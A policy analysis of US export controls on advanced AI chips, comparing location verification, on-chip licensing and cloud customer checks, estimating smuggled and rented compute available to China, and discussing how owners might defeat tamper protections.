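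The seller still has to look beyond the second layer, because "knowledge" under export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. If the reseller advertises to companies in Shenzhen, the seller has good reason to ask for a list of tenants. WilmerHale concludes that the rule requires closer checks on these more distant customers. BIS could clarify this duty by stating that when a data center's customer is itself a reseller, the seller must also obtain the reseller's customer checks.

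Resellers have a legitimate reason to object to sharing their tenant lists, because the neocloud could use them to rent to those tenants directly at a better price. As a compromise, resellers could give the lists to an independent auditor, who would report only the restricted-country companies and the total capacity they use. The neocloud would have to trust the auditor's result, but it could answer the chip seller without seeing the other tenants' names.

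The rule is harder to apply to clients of an AI service. Its preamble, which Holland & Knight quotes, clearly covers a Japanese company that trains a model and delivers it to a client in Beijing. It is less clear whether the company is "providing" a model when the model stays in Japan and the client pays only for answers. Counting the computing power each client uses is also difficult, because the same chips may serve thousands of clients in an hour. BIS could resolve part of this by explaining how to divide shared capacity among clients.

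### Limits on anonymous sale

Identity checks on the largest customers do little if a reseller can offer the same chips to tenants it never identifies. The stalled 2024 proposal on customer identification would have partly addressed this problem by requiring foreign resellers of American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers. It would not have covered a foreign neocloud selling its own capacity through a local reseller.

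Banning all anonymous rentals would be excessive if the only aim were to prevent large-scale training. National Law Review calculates that a company would need 95 servers with eight H100s each to exceed the November limit. Servers that a marketplace finds in dozens of unconnected buildings would also be poorly suited to training one large model.

A reseller can't tell whether ten anonymous tenants are ten people or one company with ten accounts. A reasonable rule might require every reseller and marketplace to record a verified identity for each tenant, but to investigate owners and purposes only when the tenant's combined rentals become large. A student renting one chip would only have to show an identity document, while a company renting 400 would also have to explain who owned it. This would still burden small marketplaces, and some honest customers would dislike giving their names.

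### Auditing the capacity provided

Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits" to find out how much computing power a cloud provider supplies to each customer. The provider collects its allocation logs and billing records, calculates each customer's total operations and compares the records with the total number of chip-hours it billed. It reports the results to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. If the provider can't measure how heavily the chips were used, it can assume a standard utilization rate or estimate the rate from power use.

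This comparison makes it harder to leave out a customer, because that customer's chip-hours would be missing from the total. In the Johor example, the reseller's 400 chips would run for 864,000 chip-hours over 90 days. The neocloud's audit would correctly attribute all of them to the reseller but would not identify the software firm. An auditor could then ask for the reseller's records and check that its tenants' hours also add up to 864,000. If they came to only 700,000, the reseller would have to explain the other 164,000. It might have left chips idle or omitted a tenant.

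To check compliance with the November limit, the audits would also need to record the most chips each tenant had at one time, because the limit applies to capacity. A restricted-country company that rents 2,000 H100s for 30 days uses 1.44 million chip-hours, the same as one that rents 200 for 300 days, but only the first is over the limit. Avellar and Grunewald make this distinction too, noting that total computing is relevant to limits on training and that the rate available at a given moment is relevant to limits on capacity.

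With reports due twice a year, the software firm could start a 90-day rental in January, finish training its model in April and appear in a report in July. The report might support a penalty, but it would be too late to prevent the training. An automatic warning whenever a tenant's capacity approached the limit would be more useful, although the neocloud could send one only if its resellers had already given it the tenants' names.

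A tenant could also spread its work across unrelated providers, so Avellar and Grunewald think the audits would probably need a system for providers to share information, like the one banks use to detect fraud. They rate the audits "medium" for effectiveness and describe them as novel and relatively invasive. To limit the burden, they suggest auditing only the records of customers above a certain size in high-risk countries. The size threshold would have to be applied carefully to resellers, because a large tenant can look like several small ones.

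BIS may be able to start without a new law. Avellar and Grunewald write that it can already attach restrictions on cloud services to chip export licences. Since November, most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia have needed a licence, so BIS could make audits of the neocloud and its resellers a condition of approval. American-owned data centers there don't need the country licence, so BIS would have to find another way to include them.

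## Which chips escape checks run by the chip's vendor?

Nvidia can make neoclouds install Fleet Intelligence because they want to keep buying its chips. It also controls the chips' firmware, so it can update them to respond to location checks. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have similar power over the chips they design. No US law yet requires any of them to use that power for tracking, and some have little reason to.

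### How much computing power each designer supplies

The research organization Epoch AI estimates in its public database, *AI Chip Sales*, that Nvidia supplied 62.5% of the computing power that the major chip designers shipped from April to June 2026. Google supplied 25.4%, Amazon 4.6%, AMD 4.1% and Huawei 3.2%. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* reports these figures.

The database measures computing power in H100 equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s. These peak speeds are theoretical, and a chip with slow memory or poor software may do less useful work than its score suggests.

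Most designers don't publish how many chips they sell, so the researchers estimate the numbers from revenue and spending. For Nvidia, they divide its chip revenue by estimated prices. For Google, they start with its spending at Broadcom, the US company that turns Google's designs into finished chips and orders them from a foundry. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent about $12 billion on TPUs with Broadcom in 2025, at prices from around $4,100 for one version to $12,000 for the TPUv7. Google therefore pays far less for each H100 equivalent than Nvidia's customers do, so a ranking by revenue would greatly understate the importance of TPUs.

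The 90% confidence intervals typically run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. The figures for Amazon have been especially unreliable. In January 2026 the researchers estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, and a month later Amazon reported 1.4 million.

The database also leaves out some designers, including Microsoft, Meta, Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras. Epoch's researchers think the missing chips probably amount to less than 10% of the world's stock. If they also made up 10% of shipments, Nvidia's share would fall from 62.5% to about 56%.

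| Chips | Share of computing power | Can the chip sign with its own key? | Who controls the firmware? | Sold or rented? | Which law reaches the designer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium | 30.0% of shipments, April–June 2026 | Unclear from public evidence | Google, Amazon | Mostly used in-house or rented, but some TPUs are going to outside customers | US law |
| Microsoft's Maia, Meta's MTIA | Small and untracked | Unclear from public evidence | Microsoft, Meta | Mainly used in-house | US law |
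| AMD and smaller US or allied designers | 4.1% of the same shipments for AMD, others untracked | Depends on the model | Each designer | Mostly sold | US law, directly or through the foundry |
| Huawei's Ascend, Cambricon's Siyuan | 3.2% of the same shipments for Huawei, about 0.3% of 2025 sales for Cambricon | Unclear from public evidence | Huawei, Cambricon | Sold, and rented by Chinese clouds | Chinese law, with US limits on suppliers |
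| Nvidia's H100, H200 and older chips | Very roughly 13% of everything sold by mid-2026 | Yes for the H100, less clear for older chips | Nvidia, though an owner can decline an update | Sold | US law |

The figure for older Nvidia chips is a share of all the computing power sold over several years, so the column should not add up to 100%.

### Chips that cloud companies design for themselves

Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs, according to Epoch AI. When a TPU is in Google's own data center, Google is its designer, owner and cloud provider. Google does not need to locate the chip by timing its reply, because Google's own staff installed it.

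A government could still ask for signed replies, but Google would control the chip, the firmware and the server that passed the message on, so it would in effect be reporting on itself. An inspector who visited the building and compared its racks with Google's inventory would provide more independent evidence.

These chips also seem less likely to be smuggled. Google's latest widely available TPU comes in groups of up to 9,216 chips, which depend on Google's networking equipment and software. A thief would have trouble using a few hundred loose TPUs, whereas a stolen server full of H100s is much closer to a complete product.

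BIS gets some information about custom chips that go abroad from the monthly reports on shipments to American companies in Malaysia and the other four listed countries. National Law Review notes that each report must list the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, the quantity and the total processing performance. The chip doesn't need to be able to identify itself, so the reports should work as well for a TPU as for an H100. But they only record deliveries, so they can't show whether a chip is still there a year later.

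When Google or Amazon rents out a TPU or Trainium chip, identifying the tenant is more useful than tracking the chip, and the cloud provider is well placed to do it. Meta's MTIA chips mostly do Meta's own work, and they have neither an outside buyer for a vendor to track nor a tenant for a cloud provider to verify. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of them, though most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power.

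### TPUs in other companies' data centers

Google has begun to supply TPUs in other ways. Hindustan Times, citing Bloomberg, reports a $35 billion deal under which the AI developer Anthropic leases TPUs and Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of the financing. Epoch expected Google to start selling TPUs to outside customers in 2026.

If the neocloud in Johor buys 1,000 TPUv7s and installs them in its own building, Google can no longer count them in person. The neocloud could move them, resell them or rent them to the software firm with a parent in Beijing. Google would have to rely on the neocloud to tell it where the chips were, unless the chips supported location verification.

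The seller would also face the same export rules as a seller of H100s. It would need a country licence for Malaysia and would have to ask about the neocloud's customers. If Congress passed the Chip Security Act, the TPUs would probably need one of its security mechanisms, because the bill covers advanced data-center chips from any designer.

It is less obvious who would run the check. Google designs the chip and presumably controls its firmware, but Broadcom may have the contract with the buyer. Broadcom might then know who was supposed to have the chips, but only Google could make the chips sign a reply, so a vendor-run check would need both companies to cooperate.

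Leased chips could be easier to track than sold ones, because the owner can reserve the right to inspect them and take them back, and so has a reason to keep track of them. Those rights help only if the owner uses them, and a financing company that owns thousands of TPUs might care mostly about being paid.

### Smaller American and allied designers

AMD sells its AI chips to outside companies, as Nvidia does, so the same kinds of check would make sense for both. AMD could presumably build a service like Fleet Intelligence but does not appear to have announced a comparable requirement for neoclouds. US authorities have hidden trackers in server shipments, including some with AMD chips, which suggests that investigators think smugglers want those chips.

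A neocloud that dislikes Nvidia's requirement could therefore buy from AMD, but programs written for Nvidia's CUDA software do not run unchanged on AMD's alternative. AMD has a tool that translates some of the code, but Anna Wu, an investment strategist quoted by Hindustan Times, considers moving AI work off Nvidia slow and costly. Supply is also limited, so Nvidia's requirement will probably drive away few honest customers in the short run. A customer that cannot legally buy any advanced chip may be more willing to accept these difficulties.

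Other designers are much smaller. Intel missed its 2024 target of $500 million in sales of its Gaudi chips and wrote off $361 million of related inventory in 2025. Cerebras has a large contract with OpenAI but has published little about its shipments. Groq told investors to expect $500 million in revenue in 2025. Nvidia has since taken over much of Groq's business, and Groq's technology could eventually come under Nvidia's checks if Nvidia absorbs Groq's products.

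Having every small designer build its own network of landmark servers would be wasteful, because a landmark can time a signed reply from any make of chip if the verifier has the right public keys. A government or an independent company could run one network for all the designers, who would only need to supply the keys and the firmware.

### Approved and authorized designers

US law can reach a chip designer abroad through the foundry that makes its chips. The existing US control on advanced chips made abroad, a foreign direct product rule, can apply to a chip because it was made with US technology.

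The categories of approved and authorized designers come from *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote to help foundries and packaging companies comply with chip controls. A packaging company encloses a piece of finished silicon, often together with memory, so that it can go on a circuit board.

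The problem for a foundry is that it may not know what a chip is for. BIS therefore presumes that certain chips made with advanced processes are restricted data-center chips. Under the January 2025 rule, a foundry had three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer was approved or authorized.
- An eligible foundry packaged the chip and vouched for its capabilities.
- An approved packaging company did the packaging and vouched for them.

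All three required statements and reports to BIS, according to ArentFox Schiff, a law firm.

An approved designer is a company on a list published by BIS. An authorized designer does not need to be on the list but must meet certain conditions, including having its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in group A:1 or A:5. These groups consist mainly of US allies.

The November rule makes these categories more important in two ways. First, designers from certain countries, including China and the five that now need country licences, can no longer use either packaging route and generally have to be approved or authorized instead. Second, a foundry or packaging company needs a licence to send a restricted data-center chip anywhere in the world for a designer that is neither approved nor authorized.

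Suppose a start-up in Tel Aviv designs an AI chip and orders 10,000 from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the world's largest contract chipmaker. Holland & Knight points out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized because Israel is outside the eligible countries. Unless BIS has already approved the start-up, TSMC needs a licence to ship the chips, even to a data center in Texas. The licence requirement could delay a legitimate company with no connection to China.

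The rule treats a designer's location and its ultimate parent's headquarters as separate criteria. A chip-design firm in Singapore with a parent in Beijing would therefore raise a problem on both grounds. Foundries must trace corporate ownership much as cloud providers do, but they have far fewer customers to investigate.

### What a foundry can and cannot control

Foundries are a good place to apply controls because so few make leading-edge chips. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors and also supplies its rivals. A designer that cannot use TSMC has few alternatives outside China.

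Until the United States tightened export controls, Huawei relied on TSMC for the main silicon in its Ascend chips and on imported memory. Epoch's best estimate is that Huawei produced about 800,000 Ascends in 2025. The US Commerce Department's figure was only 200,000, but Epoch suggests that it may cover only chips made entirely within China. If so, about three-quarters of that year's production depended on foreign parts, some of which Huawei may have stockpiled.

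The foundry knows who designed a chip but usually doesn't know who will use it. If an approved designer sells 1,000 chips to a smuggler, the foundry will still have followed every rule. Approval also doesn't seem to require that the chip contain an attestation key or support a location check, since neither Holland & Knight nor National Law Review mentions such a condition. BIS could consider adding one, which would bring many small designers into a common system without BIS having to negotiate with each of them. New designs would need time to comply, and the condition would not cover chips that foundries had already made.

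Foundry controls are weakest against manufacturers inside China. SMIC, the country's leading foundry, makes the Siyuan 590 AI chip for Cambricon, a Beijing designer. BIS can make it harder for SMIC to buy American equipment, but it cannot expect SMIC to ask permission before delivering chips to Cambricon.

### Chinese chips

Huawei's chips provide a small share of the world's computing power, but still a large amount. Epoch estimates that Huawei's 2025 Ascend chips had the computing power of 530,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That is about 700 times what the November rule lets a foreign data center provide to restricted-country companies without a licence.

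Cambricon is much smaller. It sold about 110,000 Siyuan 590s in 2025, each with roughly a quarter of an H100's peak speed, for a total of about 29,000 H100 equivalents. Estimates of the Siyuan's speed vary, so this total is less certain than the number of chips sold. Bloomberg reported that Cambricon's target for 2026 was 500,000 chips across its products.

Huawei and Cambricon may be technically able to track their chips, but they seem to have little reason to do so for BIS. China's internet regulator demanded explanations from Nvidia because the H20 might be able to report its location. The regulator therefore seems unlikely to let Chinese chips respond to landmark servers run by the US government.

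Even a perfect record of every Nvidia chip would leave out Huawei's Ascend chips. This is a problem for a government trying to find out who can train very large models, but not for an agency trying to prevent the diversion of American chips, which does not need to confirm that an Ascend is in China.

BIS has tried to discourage the use of Ascend chips. In May 2025 it warned that using certain models without its authorization could break US export rules, because Huawei had probably obtained them in violation of those rules. A Chinese cloud company that buys nothing from the United States has much less to lose by ignoring that warning than a multinational bank with an office in New York.

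### Nvidia chips already in use

Fleet Intelligence cannot attest Nvidia chips older than Blackwell, even though Nvidia is willing to run checks.

By a rough calculation from Epoch's published figures, these older chips made up about 13% of the world's computing power in mid-2026. Epoch estimates that Nvidia had sold about 4.3 million H100s and H200s by October 2025, and that all the chips it tracked came to about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of that year. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the total grew 2.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026. If that growth was steady, the total would have reached about 32 million H100 equivalents by mid-2026.

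A second calculation gives a similar figure. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of the same research, reports that Blackwell chips made up half of all the computing power sold by mid-2026. If the other designers' share of that total was close to their 37.5% share of recent shipments, older Nvidia chips would make up about 12.5%. The close match is partly luck, because neither calculation allows for chips that owners have retired, and the first leaves out H100s and H200s sold after October 2025.

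Existing prototypes show that an H100 owner could in principle install firmware that supports a location check. It is less clear whether this is possible on the A100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2020. Some A100s have probably gone out of service, since AI chips typically last three to six years, but others may still be running where nobody monitors them.

Some of the older chips are in China legally. Nvidia made versions for Chinese customers, such as the A800, H800 and H20, which made up around 15% of its AI chip sales during the periods when the United States allowed them. A location check that failed to rule out China for an H20 would not be a sign of smuggling. The verifier would have to know the chip's model and original buyer to interpret the result. A buyer in China would also have little reason to install the update needed for the check.

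### Customer verification on any make of chip

A cloud provider can ask for a customer's name and owners without knowing how the chip's firmware works. The questions are the same whether the customer rents H100s, TPUs or Ascends. If the rules depend on capacity, the provider must convert different chips into a common measure, but this is straightforward. A TPUv7 runs at 2.3 times the H100's speed, so about 330 TPUv7s would reach the November rule's limit of 12 million TPP, compared with about 760 H100s.

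The largest providers also use several makes of chip. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, which estimates that they also accounted for around half of Nvidia's revenue from its leading AI chips between 2023 and 2025. All five are based in the United States, so a general American law on customer verification could cover the capacity they rent out, whoever designed the chips, but it would not cover the large amount they use themselves.

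No such general law exists yet. The November rule applies to foreign data centers because their chips contain American technology, so it can cover a neocloud in Johor whether it uses AMD's chips or Nvidia's. BIS can also attach conditions to American chips exported to China, and it already requires Chinese recipients of some chips to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access.

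A Chinese cloud company that runs Huawei's chips in China has no American vendor or export licence that could require checks. It may know its customers well, because Chinese rules generally require online services to record users' real identities. But those records are kept for the Chinese authorities, and BIS has no power to demand them. If the same company put Huawei's Ascend chips in a data center in Malaysia, the Malaysian government could require it to identify its tenants there. The US government would have to persuade Malaysia to do so, because it could not threaten to withhold chips that the United States did not supply.

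## Which users does each kind of check see?

Even if every AI chip supported location checks and needed a licence to run, and every cloud provider verified its customers, each check would reveal different users, and some users would escape all of them.

The table compares the checks in seven cases, assuming each check works as intended. The designs in the licensing column are mostly still proposals.

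| Case | Location verification | On-chip licensing | Customer verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chip smuggled to a forbidden country | No reply, or one too slow to rule the country out | A request to renew the licence, but not where the chip is | Nothing from cloud providers, though the seller may have spotted a suspicious buyer |
| A chip in its permitted place, owned by a restricted-country subsidiary | Nothing wrong | The owner and its parent, if the authority asks | The parent, if the seller checks the buyer |
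| A chip in its permitted place, rented to a restricted-country company | Nothing wrong | The chip's owner, but not the tenant | The tenant and its parent |
| A tenant of a large US cloud | Nothing about the tenant | The cloud company's name | The tenant, if the provider asks |
| A tenant of a foreign neocloud | Nothing about the tenant | The neocloud's name | The company that signed the contract |
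| A lawful owner with a forbidden purpose | Nothing wrong | The stated purpose, and in some designs the size of the computation | The purpose stated before the sale |
| A stolen or borrowed cloud account | Nothing wrong | Nothing wrong | The account holder, and perhaps unusual logins |

### Smuggled chips

A location check cannot prove that a chip is in Shenzhen, so the verifier has to interpret a slow or missing reply. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once and that some data centers have no outside connection, so a chip that doesn't reply may still be where it should be.

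Failed checks would still give investigators leads. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, recommends location checks in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), partly because the checks would show which devices had gone missing and which exporters and later owners had handled them.

Because owners can request Petrie's offline licences by email, a front company in Johor could renew a licence and forward the file to Shenzhen. The authority would see an ordinary application. It could cut the chip off only if a location check, an inspection or a tip gave it a reason to refuse.

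Cloud providers' customer checks do not help against chip smuggling, because the smuggler is not their customer. The company that sold the chip had a better chance of catching the smuggler. CNAS considers two main smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers. These companies may have no offices or business history, which a careful seller could notice. In the other, a front company runs a real cloud service, buys chips in bulk and sends only some of them to China, which is harder to spot.

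### Chips owned by subsidiaries

Chinese companies have also asked to own advanced chips abroad. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

If a subsidiary did obtain such chips, they would pass every location check. A seller that traced the buyer's owners would find the parent company, but no cloud provider would check the subsidiary, because it would be using its own machines.

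Ownership can also change after the sale. If a Chinese company bought a Malaysian data center a year after its chips arrived, the seller's original check would have been correct and the chips would not have moved. A licensing authority that asked about ownership at every renewal might learn of the takeover within months.

None of this covers purchases inside the United States. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) notes that sales to US companies operating there are not exports under BIS's authority, even if they have foreign parent companies.

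### Tenants

A chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor, as CSIS points out. A licensing authority would normally see only the cloud company that owned the chip, so identifying the tenant depends on customer verification.

The tenants of the largest leases should be easy to identify. Tan cites a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. DayOne, which runs the two largest data centers in Johor that researchers have linked to Chinese tenants, gets 69% of its revenue from a single technology company with a short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this company is probably ByteDance. A provider that depends so heavily on one customer knows who that customer is. Customer verification is more likely to miss smaller tenants and those that rent through an intermediary.

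A large US cloud also knows its account holders, but it may have no duty to trace their owners, especially if the chips are in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services* relays a Reuters review of more than 50 public tender documents, which indicated that Chinese organizations had used A100s and H100s through these clouds. The documents show that the practice existed, but not how common it was. When ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power served companies headquartered in China, none would say, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

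The US government may know more than the public does, because US surveillance law lets it collect intelligence from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Tan thinks this law is probably one reason Chinese companies prefer to rent in third countries. But intelligence agencies choose their targets, so they don't check every customer.

Suppliers have pressed foreign neoclouds to look more closely at their tenants. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* relays a Financial Times report that Nvidia told cloud partners worldwide to provide at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. According to a CNBC report relayed in Akshita Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, some chip sellers went further after the November rule and told neoclouds to exclude Chinese companies altogether.

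A neocloud cannot follow either instruction without finding out where its tenants have their headquarters. But a quota is a poor substitute for BIS's limit. A neocloud with 20,000 H100s could rent 9,800 of them to one Chinese company and stay within Nvidia's quota, although BIS requires a licence for more than about 760.

Tenants can also rent chips outside Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, has discussed renting clusters of at least 8,000 Blackwell chips in Europe. BIS's country licences for Malaysia and its neighbours would not cover such a deal, but the November limit on remote access applies worldwide.

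### Owners' own use and borrowed accounts

Suppose a biology company lawfully buys 500 H100s and uses them to help design a weapon. The chips are where they are supposed to be, the company's owners are acceptable, and it doesn't rent computing power to anyone else. Neither a licence application nor a FlexHEG limit on the size of a computation would reveal what the company intended to do with the results.

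Avellar and Grunewald suggest that unusually heavy computing by a biological research lab could be a warning sign. A cloud provider might notice that, but nobody outside a company that owns its chips sees how heavily it uses them. An employee may be the most likely source of information. CNAS recommends rewards for people who report export violations, modelled on a US financial regulator's programme that has paid out more than $2.2 billion since 2011.

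When someone steals a cloud account, the customer file still accurately describes the account's owner, but not the person using it. If a hacker takes over a Japanese university's account, the provider still sees an approved customer using chips in an approved place. Logins from new countries or a sudden rise in use may make the provider suspicious, and the university may notice the bill.

A borrowed account is harder to notice because the account holder is cooperating. The university might let a Chinese company use its account for a fee, and would have no reason to complain about the bill. Either method seems better suited to small jobs than to training a large model, since few accounts can obtain 1,000 linked chips without involving the provider's sales team.

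### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It modeled the two smuggling routes and ran many simulations, using a range for each uncertain number, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. It also found 132 online listings for controlled chips in China, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. That roughly supports the median, although sellers can exaggerate their stock or advertise the same chips twice.

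Later estimates are in H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk kept CNAS's median for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025. A single indictment, in the Super Micro case, raised the 2025 median by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) makes two estimates of chip smuggling, one from each end of the route. The first starts with chips that journalists or prosecutors believe left the legal supply chain, then adjusts for false allegations and undiscovered cases, assuming that about a quarter of diverted computing power is discovered. The second multiplies the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. The first method gives a median of about 530,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, and the second gives about 700,000. Averaging the simulations gives about 660,000.

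| Source | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 chips (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 H100 equivalents, based on CNAS | 312,000 H100 equivalents (176,000 to 565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 H100 equivalents (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 H100 equivalents (189,000 to 1.3 million) |

The three estimates are not independent, since the later two use parts of CNAS's model. Two companies, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's list of alleged cases. The Megaspeed figure comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing chips may have gone somewhere other than China, so Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none were smuggled there.

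Trade records are a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but the figures cover only one route and do not show how many AI chips were in the servers.

### How much computing power do Chinese companies rent abroad?

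Estimates of rented computing power are even less certain, because few providers publish their customers' names. In April 2026, ChinaTalk put the total at about 1.03 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That was more than a third of its estimate of all the computing power available to China.

The calculation started with known or reported projects in Southeast Asia, the largest of which is a cluster in Johor that Oracle supplies to ByteDance. It added ranges for data centers in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, then increased the total to allow for undiscovered rentals, an adjustment that is necessary but close to guesswork.

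King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated lower and upper limits instead. Publicly reported rentals gave a lower limit of about 670,000 H100 equivalents. For the upper limit, King started with the roughly 20 million sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted chips sold to China, chips owned by companies that do not offer cloud services, and chips reserved for leading American AI developers. This left about 9 million available to rent. King thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower limit, because the upper limit counts all the compute available to rent, regardless of who rented it.

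By November 2026, ChinaTalk had a new model, in which rented chips made up about a fifth of China's computing power. The smaller share does not mean that Chinese companies were renting less. ChinaTalk estimated that they rented a third of China's computing power in clusters of more than 2,000 chips, or about 1.2 million H100 equivalents. Clusters of this size are the most useful for training advanced models.

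The Institute for Progress, a think tank, similarly projected that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Rimjhim Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The November rule may make the 2027 figure too high.

About 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, according to ChinaTalk. Good customer records from those three sites would reveal a lot. However, Epoch AI's data is less likely to include rentals scattered among small neoclouds.

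### What one perfect check would leave uncovered

A perfect location check would find every smuggled chip, including old ones and those in storage. Going by the median estimates, it would cover about 660,000 H100 equivalents and leave the 1.03 million that Chinese companies rented abroad. Its share of the combined total would be

$$\frac{660{,}000}{660{,}000 + 1{,}026{,}000} \approx 39\%.$$

A perfect customer check would identify the real user behind every rental outside China. It would cover the other 61% but miss all the smuggled chips, including any that a Chinese cloud company rented out inside China.

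These percentages are rough. The location check would cover 14% of the total if smuggling was at the bottom of Epoch AI's range and renting at the top of ChinaTalk's, and 73% if smuggling was at the top and renting at the bottom. The smuggling estimate also stops at the end of 2025, while the rental estimate is from April 2026.

The total also leaves out cases that nobody has measured. A perfect location check would miss subsidiaries' chips, forbidden uses by lawful owners and borrowed accounts. A perfect customer check would catch the borrowed accounts but miss companies that run their own chips. Extending customer checks to chip sales would catch more subsidiaries and front companies, though an honest buyer could still resell its chips a year later.

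Even if both checks worked perfectly, they would cover only about half of the computing power available to China. ChinaTalk estimated in April that the rest was about 460,000 H100 equivalents that China had bought legally from foreign companies and 904,000 that Chinese companies had made.

### Linking chips to tenants

A cloud provider could combine the two kinds of check by recording which chips each tenant uses. When the neocloud in Johor rented out 400 H100s, it would collect an attestation from each chip and store the chips' identities with the tenant's verified name, its parent company, and the start and end of the rental.

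An auditor could compare these records with a registry of the chips the neocloud had bought. Suppose the registry lists 1,000 chips. The records show 400 rented to a reseller and 350 to a Japanese company, and another 150 are idle but respond to queries. The neocloud then has to account for the remaining 100.

The provisioning audits that Avellar and Grunewald propose could miss this. If the neocloud had sent those 100 chips to China, its usage logs and bills would both omit them, so the totals would still match. Adding the chips' identities to the audits would reveal that they were missing. This would be especially useful against front companies that run a real cloud service with only some of the chips they buy.

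The records would also help with the November limit. If two providers identified a tenant by the same company registration number, BIS could add up the tenant's chips at both, and the signed identities would prevent it from counting any chip twice.

Nvidia reportedly already asks some neoclouds for both kinds of information. Besides the quota on Chinese customers, Tom's Hardware reports that Southeast Asian providers must use Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia cloud partners. But neither requirement makes a neocloud report which chips each tenant uses.

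Linked records would still depend on the provider for the tenant's name. If the tenant sent its own random number to the chips and signed the replies, it would be harder for a provider to attribute chips to a customer that was not using them. This would not expose a front company, which could sign the replies just as easily.

The records would also leave out the customers of resellers and of companies that sell answers from a model, unless those businesses kept similar records. A lawful owner that uses its own chips has no tenant to record, so the biology company's file would list its own name and 500 genuine chips, all in the right building.

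## How hard is each kind of check to deceive?

Deceiving a customer check takes money, paperwork and sometimes a dishonest employee, which are easier to find than the physical access and technical skill usually needed to deceive a check built into a chip. But smugglers may not need to defeat a chip's security if they can fool the people counting the chips. In a case US prosecutors brought in 2026, smugglers allegedly showed inspectors non-working copies of servers that had already gone to China.

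### When the owner is the attacker

A location check or an on-chip licence has to work against the machine's owner, whereas most computer security protects the owner from outsiders. The owner controls the building, the server and the network connection, and may have years to look for a weakness. O'Gara and colleagues point out that engineers designed the existing secure parts of chips for other threats. If export controls depended on those parts, attackers would have much more reason to study them. Recent research has shown that physical access can undermine attestation on commercial hardware.

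How hard an owner will try to deceive a check depends on what he has to lose. O'Gara and colleagues divide attackers into three groups. Some spend little and are anxious to avoid discovery, some spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and some spend heavily and don't care who finds out. A neocloud in Johor that wants to keep buying American chips has good reason to stay hidden. A company in Shenzhen running smuggled chips has less reason to, because US inspectors can't visit it.

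### Protection against tampering

A tamper-evident part shows an inspector that someone has interfered with it, as a broken seal does. A tamper-resistant part makes interference too expensive for some attackers, but not all. A tamper-responding part reacts when it detects an attack, for example by erasing its secret keys. O'Gara and colleagues reserve "tamper-proof" for a part that no relevant attacker could afford to break, and they doubt that anyone can guarantee this.

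Seals are useful where someone will look at them. If inspectors examined a few of the Johor neocloud's chips each year, an owner who feared discovery might leave all the seals intact. The same seals would do nothing in Shenzhen, where no inspector would see them and a chip has to resist an attack or respond to it on its own.

An enclosure must detect an attack before it can respond. It could contain a fine electrical mesh that senses an intrusion, or emit radio waves and measure changes in how they reflect. Much of the research on hardware security concerns smart cards and other low-power devices. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so those results may not apply to it.

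Erasing the key is a particularly good response to tampering for a location check. The chip can no longer sign its answers, so the attacker gains nothing unless he copied the key first. A licensing system needs a stronger response because the owner of a smuggled chip wants it to compute, whether or not it can prove its identity. The designer would have to make the chip unable to start without the key, or have the enclosure permanently disable the chip.

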